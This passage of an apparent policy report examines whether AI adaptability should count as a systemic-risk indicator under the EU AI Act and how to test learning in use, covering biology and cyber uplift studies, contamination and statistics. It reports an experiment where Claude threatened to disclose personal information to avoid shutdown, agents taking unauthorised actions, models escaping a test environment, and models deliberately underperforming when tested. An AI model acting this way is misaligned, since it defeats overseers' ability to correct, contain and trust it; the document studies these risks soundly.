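Tests can also miss competence if they give the model too little room to work. The Act's compute threshold has a related weakness because it counts the operations used in training. Carey points out that developers may shift computing to inference, when a trained model produces its answers. This could reduce the training total while making the model better at doing a wide range of tasks autonomously. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, add that the threshold may overlook small systems embedded in critical infrastructure and cover large models that society hardly relies on.

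*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much models gain from extra computing when their weights stay the same. It covered up to 12 models and seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity. On the five main benchmarks, each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. The harness summarized earlier work when the context grew too long, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. Depending on the condition, the harness reported either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved.

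Larger token budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A test with one small, fixed budget may therefore understate capability more with each new generation of models. However, not all of this gain comes from learning. A model with more tokens can check its work or try more approaches it already knows, and when an attempt ends at the first correct answer, repeated guessing can also raise the score.

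The models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI and were among the most advanced of their time. The argument about training compute depends on a model below the 10^25 threshold being able to catch up with one above it by learning in use, and the experiment doesn't show this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does support part of the argument, since one of its recitals says that risk assessment should include the computing resources available at inference.

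The first two arguments are about how a dangerous capability could escape notice, not about a particular harm, so they could apply to any of the four specified risks.

### Less expertise needed for misuse

A model could lower the barriers to entry by explaining a procedure to someone who then carries it out, or by doing the work itself. Adaptability matters most when the procedure is unfamiliar to the model too, perhaps because it involves unusual equipment or an undocumented computer system. It helps a misuser only if the model works out the procedure correctly, the misuser can act on the result, and the main obstacle was a lack of expertise rather than a lack of materials or money.

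The largest public test of whether explanations are enough is a randomized trial in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives but no protocols. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

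The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), not a significant difference (P = 0.759). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in the cell-growing task, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added a pooled analysis, which estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

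The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than for no effect. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also tested how novices learn with a model's help more than how models learn. Most of the tasks used established techniques that were probably covered in the models' training data. The main exception was molecular cloning, where participants had to choose materials to match particular genetic sequences, so a model had to reason from details that were new to it. The models often produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong reagents. Participants with access to the models asked for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. The models therefore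 did poorly on the task that came closest to testing adaptation, but the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

Evidence on newer models is thin. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than an internet-only group. This effect is much larger than in the laboratory, but the study involved no physical work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing its own model, Beam, with Kimi K3. Novices wrote a plan, which Reflection assessed against 14 indicators, and did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it also reported a small sample with a significant outlier, so it is safer to call the result inconclusive.

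In cybersecurity, the model can do the work itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit.

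In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results support the claim that a model can replace some of an attacker's expertise, at least against small and weakly defended networks, though someone still had to direct the model and give it access to the network. The results are weaker evidence about adaptation. The model had to discover how the network was laid out and use those discoveries in later steps, so it was learning new facts within its context, but the attack methods may well have been familiar. In AISI's tests of separate skills, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level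 tasks 73% of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. A model this skilled might finish the simulated attack by applying techniques it already knew to an unfamiliar network.

AISI designed the simulation to measure how far a model can get, and its results don't separate learning from existing skill. The rise from 3 completions to 6 isn't evidence that the model learned during use either. Different checkpoints normally have different weights, so the rise probably reflects further training or, with only ten attempts per checkpoint, chance.

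### Obstacles, including human control

An agent that learns from an error message and tries another approach may respond to human restrictions in the same way. To do so, it must keep pursuing its goal when blocked, be able to find a way around the obstacle, and treat a deliberate limit like a technical fault. The last condition concerns the model's tendencies, and the ability to learn quickly does not imply it.

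Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information it had also found there unless they cancelled the shutdown. Adaptation played a part, because everything specific to the threat came from the context. But a model could have understood the same emails just as well and done nothing, so the threat also depended on the model's disposition to act that way. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations during testing. These incidents make the concern less hypothetical, but they don't show how much adaptation contributed.

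Some obstacles also change in response to the model. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally trigger security alerts. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), researchers added AI agents as defenders to other simulated networks, and attacking agents' success rates fell from 41–100% to 0–55%. In one scenario, a defender built on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. Success on an undefended network is therefore poor evidence that a model can adapt to active resistance. The study concerns network security, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether people could stop a model they had deployed themselves.

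The Code's text only partly supports the link between adaptability and loss of control. It lists two tendencies, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, along with self-improvement and self-replication, but an assessor has to infer that learning new tasks would make these more dangerous. The inference is more direct for cyber offence, because that entry already mentions operational use and attack scaling, and a model that adapts to defences would help an attacker with both.

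### One model in many products

Hundreds of products may use the same model. Hacker and colleagues call the resulting danger a single-model systemic risk. If a leading language model produces biased output, the error may appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Adaptability adds to this danger by making one model good enough for many jobs, so firms have less reason to train or buy specialized ones. Of all the arguments, this one most closely fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to spread at scale across the value chain.

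Products built on the same model share its weights, and therefore any fault in how it learns. If the weights are fixed, what the model learns in one firm's product does not carry over to another firm's. But if the model too readily accepts false instructions in a document, for example, an attacker could exploit that fault in many products. Shared weights could also let someone reuse a method of personalised manipulation across many services.

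Hacker and colleagues support the general argument with examples and comparisons to financial crises. They do not measure how much adaptability contributes to systemic risk. AISI's simulated attacks and the biology trial do not provide evidence on this either, because each tested models in a single setting.

| Pathway | Specified risks it could affect | What the Code's text supports | What an assessor has to infer |
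|---|---|---|---|
| Untested uses | Any of the four | Adaptive learning is a potential risk source | The tested tasks don't predict the harmful new one |
| Capability missing from training compute | Any of the four | Assessment should include computing resources at inference | Learning in use can make up for less training compute |
| Less expertise needed | CBRN, cyber offence | Significantly lowering barriers to entry is part of both risks | Learning unfamiliar procedures lowers them beyond what existing knowledge does |
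| Adapting to obstacles | Loss of control, cyber offence | Resistance to goal modification, power-seeking and self-improvement may lead to loss of control | The model treats human limits as obstacles, and learning helps it get past them |
| One model in many products | Any of the four, especially harmful manipulation | Risk may grow with a model's reach; manipulation may target large populations | The shared fault lies in how the model learns or adapts |

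### Objections and replies

Adaptability is a large part of what makes general-purpose models useful. A small firm can give a model its own manuals and get help with its own machines, without paying for training. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* suggests that network defenders benefit too. Listing this benefit as a risk source is less perverse than it may seem, because it only means that a provider has to consider it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also calls for methods that reduce risks while preserving beneficial capabilities.

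This will probably be harder for adaptability than for dangerous knowledge. A developer can try to remove a hazardous topic from the training data, but it is difficult to see how one could make a model that learns only harmless tasks. Safeguards would mostly have to control access, tools and use. The objection does have force if nearly every useful model is highly adaptable, because the criterion would then do little to distinguish one model from another. (Whether adaptability adds information beyond general capability is a question for classification.)

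Critics can also object that being able to do something is different from being inclined to do it. The Code makes this distinction by listing capabilities, propensities (a model's tendencies) and affordances separately. The objection works well against the argument about obstacles, which depends on a bad tendency. It works less well against the argument about expertise, because a human misuser supplies the intention and the model only has to comply. Safeguards such as refusals could still prevent the harm, so evidence that a model learns quickly does not show that the released product is dangerous.

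Deployment may matter more than the model. How much a model can learn in use depends on its memory, tools and computing budget, and usually on what other people build around it. Carey argues that the Act leaves a gap because it defines systemic risk at the level of the model, while the risk materializes in systems, most of which are subject to much lighter duties. The Code partly addresses this gap. It applies only to models, but under its recitals providers should consider the system architecture and other software that the model may be integrated into, as far as they can reasonably foresee.

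It is also still worth assessing the model itself because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, providers can address some risks more effectively in the model than downstream developers could separately. Because a result from one setup cannot establish how the model will behave in every product, an assessor should report adaptability together with the setup that produced it.

Carey makes the more basic objection that "systemic risk" is too uncertain a category for its role in the Act. The standard for high-impact capabilities keeps moving and is always based on earlier models, and it is unclear whether the indicators in Annex XIII are exhaustive or how much weight each should have.

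Carey compares the problem to EU rules on fishing nets, which aimed to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to keep catching the large ones. The worry is that law can turn unsettled science into a fixed norm. Adaptability has no agreed measure, so the Commission might choose a bad one if it chose too early.

Carey does not conclude that general-purpose models should go unregulated. One reply is to base the criterion on specific risks rather than the abstract category of systemic risk. Evaluators can investigate whether learning in use makes a specified kind of cyber-attack easier, even if lawyers disagree about the outer limits of systemic risk. But this approach can neglect other harms. Carey warns that leaving the details to providers will favour risks that technical methods can quantify, and Hacker and colleagues complain that the four specified risks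 largely leave out discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights.

The Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader rule, but conclude that, as the Act stands, a risk qualifies only if the most advanced models raise it significantly above the level posed by less advanced ones. On this reading, an argument about adaptability must compare more advanced models with less advanced ones. AISI's simulated attack provides such a comparison, although it measures attack capability as a whole rather than adaptability alone. The biology trial compared access to models with access to the internet alone, so even a clear positive result would not have shown that the most advanced models pose more risk than their predecessors.

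## Designing a test that measures learning rather than existing skill

AISI's simulated network attack did not separate learning from existing skill. To do that, an evaluator has to compare the model's results with matching attempts in which the model could not learn. The test also needs tasks that are separate from one another and that the model cannot already do. Designing the tasks comes first, because a mistake in dividing them up or making them new affects every figure the evaluator computes afterwards.

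### What counts as a distinct task

The AI Act does not define "task". While the Act was still in draft, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, compared four approaches to the problem: quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence.

To measure quantity, an evaluator counts how many tasks on an agreed list a system can do and sets a minimum number. The result depends heavily on the list. O*NET, the United States government's database of occupations, divides work into about 19,500 task statements, or into 300 broader activities. At the finest level, it separates "recommending" economic policies from "advising" on them. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. An evaluator could therefore credit the same model with thousands of office tasks or with a few dozen. Uuk and colleagues suggest keeping overlap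 small and choosing a sensible level of abstraction, but give no rule for either.

Performance is how well the system does each task. A crude autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report, but badly, so each task needs a pass mark. Adaptability is how easily the system takes on further tasks, for example from a few examples or none. Uuk and colleagues include fine-tuning here as well as prompting, which matches the broader reading of Annex XIII. Emergence refers to abilities that appear as developers make models larger. Evaluators often cannot predict these abilities, and failing to observe them is weak evidence that a system lacks them.

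The four approaches were meant to distinguish general-purpose systems from narrow ones, and Uuk and colleagues proposed that passing a threshold on any one could be enough to classify a system as general-purpose. In a test of learning, the evaluator measures adaptability, uses quantity and performance to help set up the test, and treats emergence mainly as a reason to repeat the test on each new model.

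None of this settles when two tasks count as different. The ARC Prize Foundation needed a rule for this when it built a benchmark of small invented games that come without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule is fairly lenient. If each game needs a 100-line program and the two programs share 80 lines, a joint program would need 120 lines, only 40% less than 200, so the games would still count as distinct. The rule is also hard to apply to tasks that no short program can solve, such as advising on an unfamiliar legal code.

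In a test of learning, it may be better to treat two tasks as distinct if the material that teaches one does not teach the other. An evaluator can check this by giving the model the manual for task A and then setting task B. If A's manual helps about as much as B's own, A and B count as one task. "4 plim 3" and "6 plim 2" would then be a single task, while an operation with a different rule would be a second. The result could vary between models, since a stronger model may get more out of the wrong manual. The evaluator should therefore fix the division in advance, using human testers or an older model.

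### Making the tasks new

A task counts as new here if the model could not have learned what it needs during training. Evaluators mostly try to ensure this with private test sets, invented material, generated environments or material newer than the training data.

Each method leaves some gaps. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts them into five types, according to how information about the answers reaches the model. In direct contamination, the training data includes the test questions. In derivative contamination, it includes the documents the questions were based on. In temporal contamination, it includes the outcome the model is supposed to predict. In distributional contamination, the questions are new but follow a pattern the model has practised at length. In acquired contamination, the model finds the answers during the test.

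A private set prevents only direct contamination. For example, if a hospital writes secret genetics questions from published case reports, a model trained on those reports can answer them from memory. Private questions also tend to become less secret over time. *Schema* (2026) describes how ARC-AGI-3 limits this by dividing its games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones that only the organizers run, and 55 private ones for competitions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes other protections, including encryption and canary strings, unique markers that let developers find test files and remove them from training data. Canary strings only work if developers look for them and nobody has copied the questions without the marker. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which filters that look for matching text missed rephrased test questions,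 and training on those questions brought a model with 13 billion parameters up to GPT-4's level on the test.

Models are less likely to have already seen material that was invented for a test. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts that models must learn from to complete 1,899 tasks. The experts invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country; altered real material, such as a scientific definition; or used niche and very recent material. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts to check that the tasks were new, the model they tested solved under 1% of the tasks.

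That check shows that the model needs the context, but not that the context is enough. If a task depends on something the context leaves out, a failure is weak evidence about learning. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the CL-bench requirements it examined to the supplied material. Only 0.4% could not be derived from it, and the rest were unclear. With altered material, a model may also understand the new version and still fall back on the old one, as the flipped-label experiments showed. Fictional material may require only a familiar method under unfamiliar names, as plim does.

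In a generated environment, software creates a new instance of the task for each attempt, as in the fictional protein worlds of Filbry and colleagues. This prevents any particular instance from leaking, but the pattern the instances share can still leak. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet considered it a weakness to generate tasks from one master program, because a solver only has to work out that program. Developers can also generate practice tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model writes new puzzles in a known format, solves them, verifies the solutions and trains on the reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the model may have little left to learn during the test.

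The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its published evidence is a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt showed coloured grids only as numbers and did not mention the benchmark, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that the model had already learned the format, though it doesn't show how much this helped its score.

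To check whether a model is relying on a practised pattern, Angulo and colleagues suggest that evaluators choose harmless changes to the tasks before scoring, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and then report scores on both the original and the changed tasks. A clear drop on the changed tasks is evidence, but not proof, that the model was relying on the pattern.

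Material from after training, such as the manual for a machine released last month, is realistic and easy to find. But a new manual may be nearly identical to last year's, and the material stops being new when the next model comes out. Training cut-off dates can also be vague, so the evaluator should still test the model without the manual. Another check is to hide part of a published question and ask the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 guessed the exact wording of a missing answer option 57% of the time on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam. A model that can't supply the missing part may still have seen the question.

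Acquired contamination needs special care in a test of learning, because the test is meant to measure how the model picks up information during the attempt. Whether that information counts as contamination depends on the capability the evaluator claims to measure. Reading the manual is legitimate, and experimenting with a tool may be too, but finding the answer key in a leftover file is not. The evaluator has to list the permitted sources beforehand, isolate the test from everything else and read the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues point out that this has to happen for each run, since no benchmark designer can guarantee what a particular model will find. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models in a cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment.

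Few published evaluations give enough detail for a reader to check any of this. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents and found that none addressed all five types of contamination. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the audit's figures are rough.

### Chollet's definition, and why it is hard to compute

Chollet's 2019 paper supplies most of the theory behind measures of learning. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Two systems may end up equally good at a game, but on this view the more intelligent one is the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice. Schematically, the definition is:

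intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Chollet defines priors and experience using the length of the shortest program that can do the task. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system contains at the start. If the program has 100 characters and only 70 must be added to what the system starts with, its priors are 0.3. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, as a fraction of the same length. If examples reduce the missing part from 70 characters to 10, experience is 0.6. Information the system has already absorbed does not count again.

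Generalization difficulty is how far the solution has to go beyond the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Suppose a learner has seen only "2 plim 5 = 9", and the simplest rule that fits is to add the numbers and then add 2. For "4 plim 3", that rule gives 9, but the correct answer is 11. If the rule had also passed the test, the difficulty would be zero. The formula's version of this term also accounts for what the system knew at the start.

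Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both have priors of 0.3, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.7. Their scores are (1 × 0.5)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 1 and (1 × 0.5)/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.5, so the system that needs less experience scores twice as high.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large language model. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task, and measuring priors would mean working out what the model's billions of weights already contribute to the task. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. His original ARC puzzles assume only what he considers basic human knowledge, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. A language model that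 has read much of the internet does not have similar priors to a person, so comparing the two on ARC is still approximate. He also acknowledges that ARC did not quantify generalization difficulty, and that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict performance elsewhere.

A reply, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. This objection matters less for Annex XIII, which never mentions intelligence. A more relevant limitation is that Chollet's measure gives a low score to a system that can already do a task and so has nothing to learn. If the task is dangerous, that system is no safer than a fast learner, so an assessor also needs to measure existing capability.

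### Measures that evaluators can use

Evaluators try to hold prior knowledge and experience constant instead of calculating them. In an invented example, an evaluator writes 40 new tasks, each with its own manual. The model solves 12% of the tasks with an irrelevant manual and 45% with the right one. People with the right manual solve 85%.

The learning gain is 45 − 12 = 33 percentage points. The irrelevant manual should be about as long as the right one and look similar, so that the difference comes from the right manual's content and not from having a long technical document. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) uses a simpler control. It tests models on 87 tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of expert instructions. That is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to add the instructions, but it doesn't separate the effect of their content from the effect of having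 more guidance of any kind.

The normalized gain compares the learning gain with the distance the model had to go to match people:

(45 − 12) / (85 − 12) = 33/73 ≈ 0.45

So the manual took the model a little under halfway from its starting point to the human level. Li and colleagues instead divide the gain by the distance from the starting point to a perfect score, which here gives 33/88, or about 0.38. The human level is a better reference if some tasks are ambiguous or nearly impossible. Neither calculation measures how much people learned from the manual. If people solved 30% of the tasks with an irrelevant manual, their gain would be 55 points, and the model's gain would be 0.6 times theirs.

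A single gain in score also does not show which information helped, so evaluators can remove the information step by step. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 5, which had to build simple predictive models for published studies. The median score was 0.88 with the full paper and data, 0.80 with half the training data, 0.62 with a tenth of it, and 0.17 with none. The smaller drops were not statistically significant, because there were only nine tasks. A test of learning could similarly provide only half of a manual, or vary the number of examples between one, five and twenty. Testing several amounts guards against the flat start that Bigelow and colleagues found, in which the first few examples barely raise the score.

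Another approach is to compare the number of attempts or actions the model needs with the number people need. In ARC-AGI-3, the credit for a level falls with the square of this ratio. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. At three times as many, it would keep about 11%. Unlike the learning gain, this score penalizes blind trial and error. But the benchmark counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes without losing credit. The count may also reflect something other than learning, since according to the same paper's subtitle, perception, not planning, governs the scores. For puzzles, Chollet suggests a related measure that lets the test-taker keep asking for new examples and feedback, and scores it by how much feedback it needs before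 it is reliably correct.

Transfer means that learning one task helps with a second one. To test for it, the evaluator lets the model work on task A, then gives it task B, which uses the same method with different names and facts. The evaluator then compares the model's score on B with that of a fresh copy that never saw A. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) uses a version of this design that has agents study an environment before they know what the tasks will be, and compares their results with those of agents that did not study. This is closer to ordinary work than giving the agent exactly the right manual, because the agent has to decide what will be worth knowing.

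Retention means the model can still do the task later, in a new session without the manual. Anything it retains must be in stored notes or programs, so a retention test measures the harness as much as the model. As a check, the evaluator can also delete the stored material and repeat the test. If the score stays high, either the task was not new or some information survived the deletion.

The scoring rule can change a test's result. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compared models with and without skills under a loose and a strict scoring rule. Under loose scoring, gains were similar for all models, at 5.1% to 7.4%. Under strict scoring, they ranged from 5.8% to 19.2%, and models that were better to begin with gained far more. Depending on the rule, an evaluator could therefore conclude that strong models learn much more from instructions than weaker ones do, or only about as much. Evaluators should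 choose the main rule before running the test and report results under both.

### How much 40 tasks can show

With 40 tasks, luck has a large effect on the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score p on n independent pass-or-fail tasks as √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 45% in the example, this is √(0.45 × 0.55/40), or about 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends almost two standard errors each way, from roughly 30% to 60%.

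The evaluator can do better by pairing, which means comparing the two conditions task by task. The 12% and 45% correspond to about 5 and 18 tasks, which might be distributed like this:

| Number of tasks | Solved with the right manual | Not solved with the right manual |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the irrelevant manual | 4 | 1 |
| Not solved with the irrelevant manual | 14 | 21 |

Only the 15 tasks with different outcomes give evidence of the manual's effect. The model did better with the right manual in 14 of them. If the manuals made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in a thousand tests. The model almost certainly learned something, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Its standard error is about 8 points with pairing (9 without), so the true gain could be from about 16 to 49 points. Even if the human score were exact, the normalized gain could be from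 about 0.2 to 0.7.

Pairing helps only slightly here because the model solved so few tasks with the irrelevant manual. It can help much more when comparing two models that tend to solve the same tasks. Suppose a second model solves 60% of the tasks with the right manual. Its 15-point lead has an unpaired standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be chance. But if the second model solved the same 18 tasks as the first and 6 more, it would be ahead on all six tasks where their results differed. If there were no real difference between the models, all six would favour the same model only about 3% of the time, which is the chance of six coin tosses all landing on the same side.

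Repeated attempts also reduce noise. In an illustration by Miller, where task difficulty is evenly spread, four attempts per task halve the variance, and no number of attempts removes more than two-thirds of it. A standard error of 8 points would fall to between 5 and 6 with four attempts, and never below about 4.5 with any number. Reducing it further requires more tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 coding problems, in which pairing alone can detect a difference of 8 points between typical models, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated attempts can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

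All of this assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 40 tasks came from only 8 manuals, with five tasks each, a model that misread one manual might fail all five. In the extreme case where the model either passes or fails all five tasks from each manual, the standard error of the 45% would be about 18 percentage points. Miller found that accounting for such groups more than tripled the standard error on one reading test. The evaluator should report the number of manuals as well as the number of tasks.

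### How the test goes wrong

If tasks have leaked, the model usually scores unexpectedly high with the irrelevant manual. The clearest sign of a leak is an answer that uses a name or rule found only in the right manual, which the model was not given. A leak makes a model look better on an ordinary benchmark, but here it can make the model look less adaptable, because the model has less left to learn. If a developer has trained the model on many similar tasks with manuals, the gain from the right manual may instead be too high.

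A high control score makes the measured gain unreliable even without a leak. If the model already solves 80% of the tasks and people solve 85%, a rise of 4 points gives a normalized gain of 0.8, which is mostly noise. Zhang and Long (2026) found many cases of high control scores when they re-analysed SkillsBench in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* In 259 of the 1,421 combinations of task and model setup, the model passed every attempt without the instructions, so it could not improve. This was more common in a later batch with stronger models, where the average gain was also lower (17 points instead of 22). A smaller gain in a newer model may therefore mean only that the tasks have become too easy for it.

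Removing tasks on which the manual makes no difference biases the result. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) found only a small average gain over 607 tasks, and kept the 103 that passed its test for sensitivity to instructions. Tasks selected this way are useful for studying how instructions help, but their average gain will be higher than that of new tasks in general.

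Selecting tasks because the model failed them can also make a useless manual look helpful. A model with an even chance of solving a task will fail three times in a row one time in eight. If the evaluator then retests that task with a useless manual, the model still has an even chance of passing. Zhang and Long demonstrated the problem with a rule that decided when to supply instructions based on a model's score without them. The rule seemed to raise results by 2 to 3 points. After they shuffled the labels of the two conditions, so that the instructions could have no effect, it still seemed to raise them by 4 to 7. To avoid this, the evaluator should use one set of attempts to choose tasks and a separate set to measure the gain.

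Leading instructions give away the answer or the grading rules. Li and colleagues screened their instructions for expected outputs and task-specific numbers, but some problems got through. One task asked for a distance related to an earthquake, and the grader accepted only answers within 0.01 km of a value calculated with one particular map projection, which only the instructions named. When Zhang and Long submitted an ordinary great-circle distance for the same earthquake, it scored zero. On this task and two others with similar faults, the average gain was 74.6 points, compared with 18.7 for all tasks, so very large gains on a few tasks are a warning sign. Part of the gain on these three tasks was probably real, since the instructions also contained general advice. Stating the grading requirements in both conditions would fix the problem.

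The control condition can also receive help by accident. Zhang and Long report that one harness had 48 built-in skills, and that these appeared in 4 of the 6 control attempts the benchmark's maintainers inspected. Reading a sample of the full prompts is enough to find this kind of fault.

A poor human baseline distorts every measure that compares a model with people. In the 40-task example, the normalized gain would be 0.62 if people solved 65% of the tasks, and 0.40 if they solved 95%. The baseline may be too low because the participants were tired or unpaid, or too high because they were specialists. If scores vary widely between participants, or the baseline changes a lot when a few more take part, that suggests it is unreliable. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each of the first ARC puzzles, which shows that the puzzles were solvable but not how well an ordinary person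 would do. For the second version, the ARC Prize Foundation tested over 400 people without special training. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) argues for such large tests run by a benchmark's own developers, which can also record how long people take and which strategies they use.

Either the developer or the model may cause deliberate underperformance. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could intentionally fail a threshold to avoid regulation. They do not discuss methods, but one would be to use a poor prompt. A model might also hold back if it recognizes that it is being tested. This lowers the measured learning gain if it happens only with the right manual, and raises it if it happens only with the irrelevant one. Possible signs include a transcript in which the model works out the right answer but submits a different one, failures on easy tasks alongside successes on hard ones, and a sharp improvement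 after a small change to the prompt.

Control tests can help find such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference, and positive controls, where the effect is already known. In a learning test, the evaluator could run the irrelevant-manual condition twice and add a few tasks whose manuals state the answer. If a capable model fails those tasks, either the harness is faulty or the model is not trying. A model that holds back only on difficult or dangerous tasks would still pass.

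## Deciding what tools, memory and human help the model may use

On its own, a language model only produces one output from one context. To take a test with more than one step, it needs a harness, and the evaluator's choice of harness can change the result a great deal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, using the same weights, on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of invented games without instructions.

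### Testing a model or a system

The AI Act classifies models, so an assessor might prefer to leave the harness out. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the boundary between a model and a system is often ambiguous. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, Astra's two scores belong to two systems that contain the same model.

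Defining a model as separate from the system around it may help settle who is responsible for what, but nobody can test such a model without adding an interface, which makes it a system. The boundary between the two also changes over time. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, step-by-step written reasoning began as outside software around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. A provider may also run tools behind its API (the interface through which other software calls the model), where outside testers can't see them.

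Annex XIII takes tools into account and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* surrounding software, so the EU texts don't limit assessment to the model alone. A result is therefore best attributed to a model in a stated setup.

### Settings to fix and report

The evaluator should list the model's tools and, above all, record whether it can write and run code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a separate test in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The people who played the games for comparison had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

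Context management covers what the harness does when earlier material no longer fits in the context window, and whether it carries the model's private reasoning over from one step to the next. Memory between attempts is a separate setting. If notes from one task are available in the next, the order of the tasks affects the results, and the results are no longer independent.

Evaluators can set the computing budget in tokens, hours, money or actions, and should report both the limit and the amount used. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but Astra's two best runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000. The cheaper run cost roughly $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

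Along with the number of tries, the report should state whether the model finds out if an answer was right, and whether the score counts the first try, the best or the average. A model that solves a task one time in five has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries, even if it learns nothing from them.

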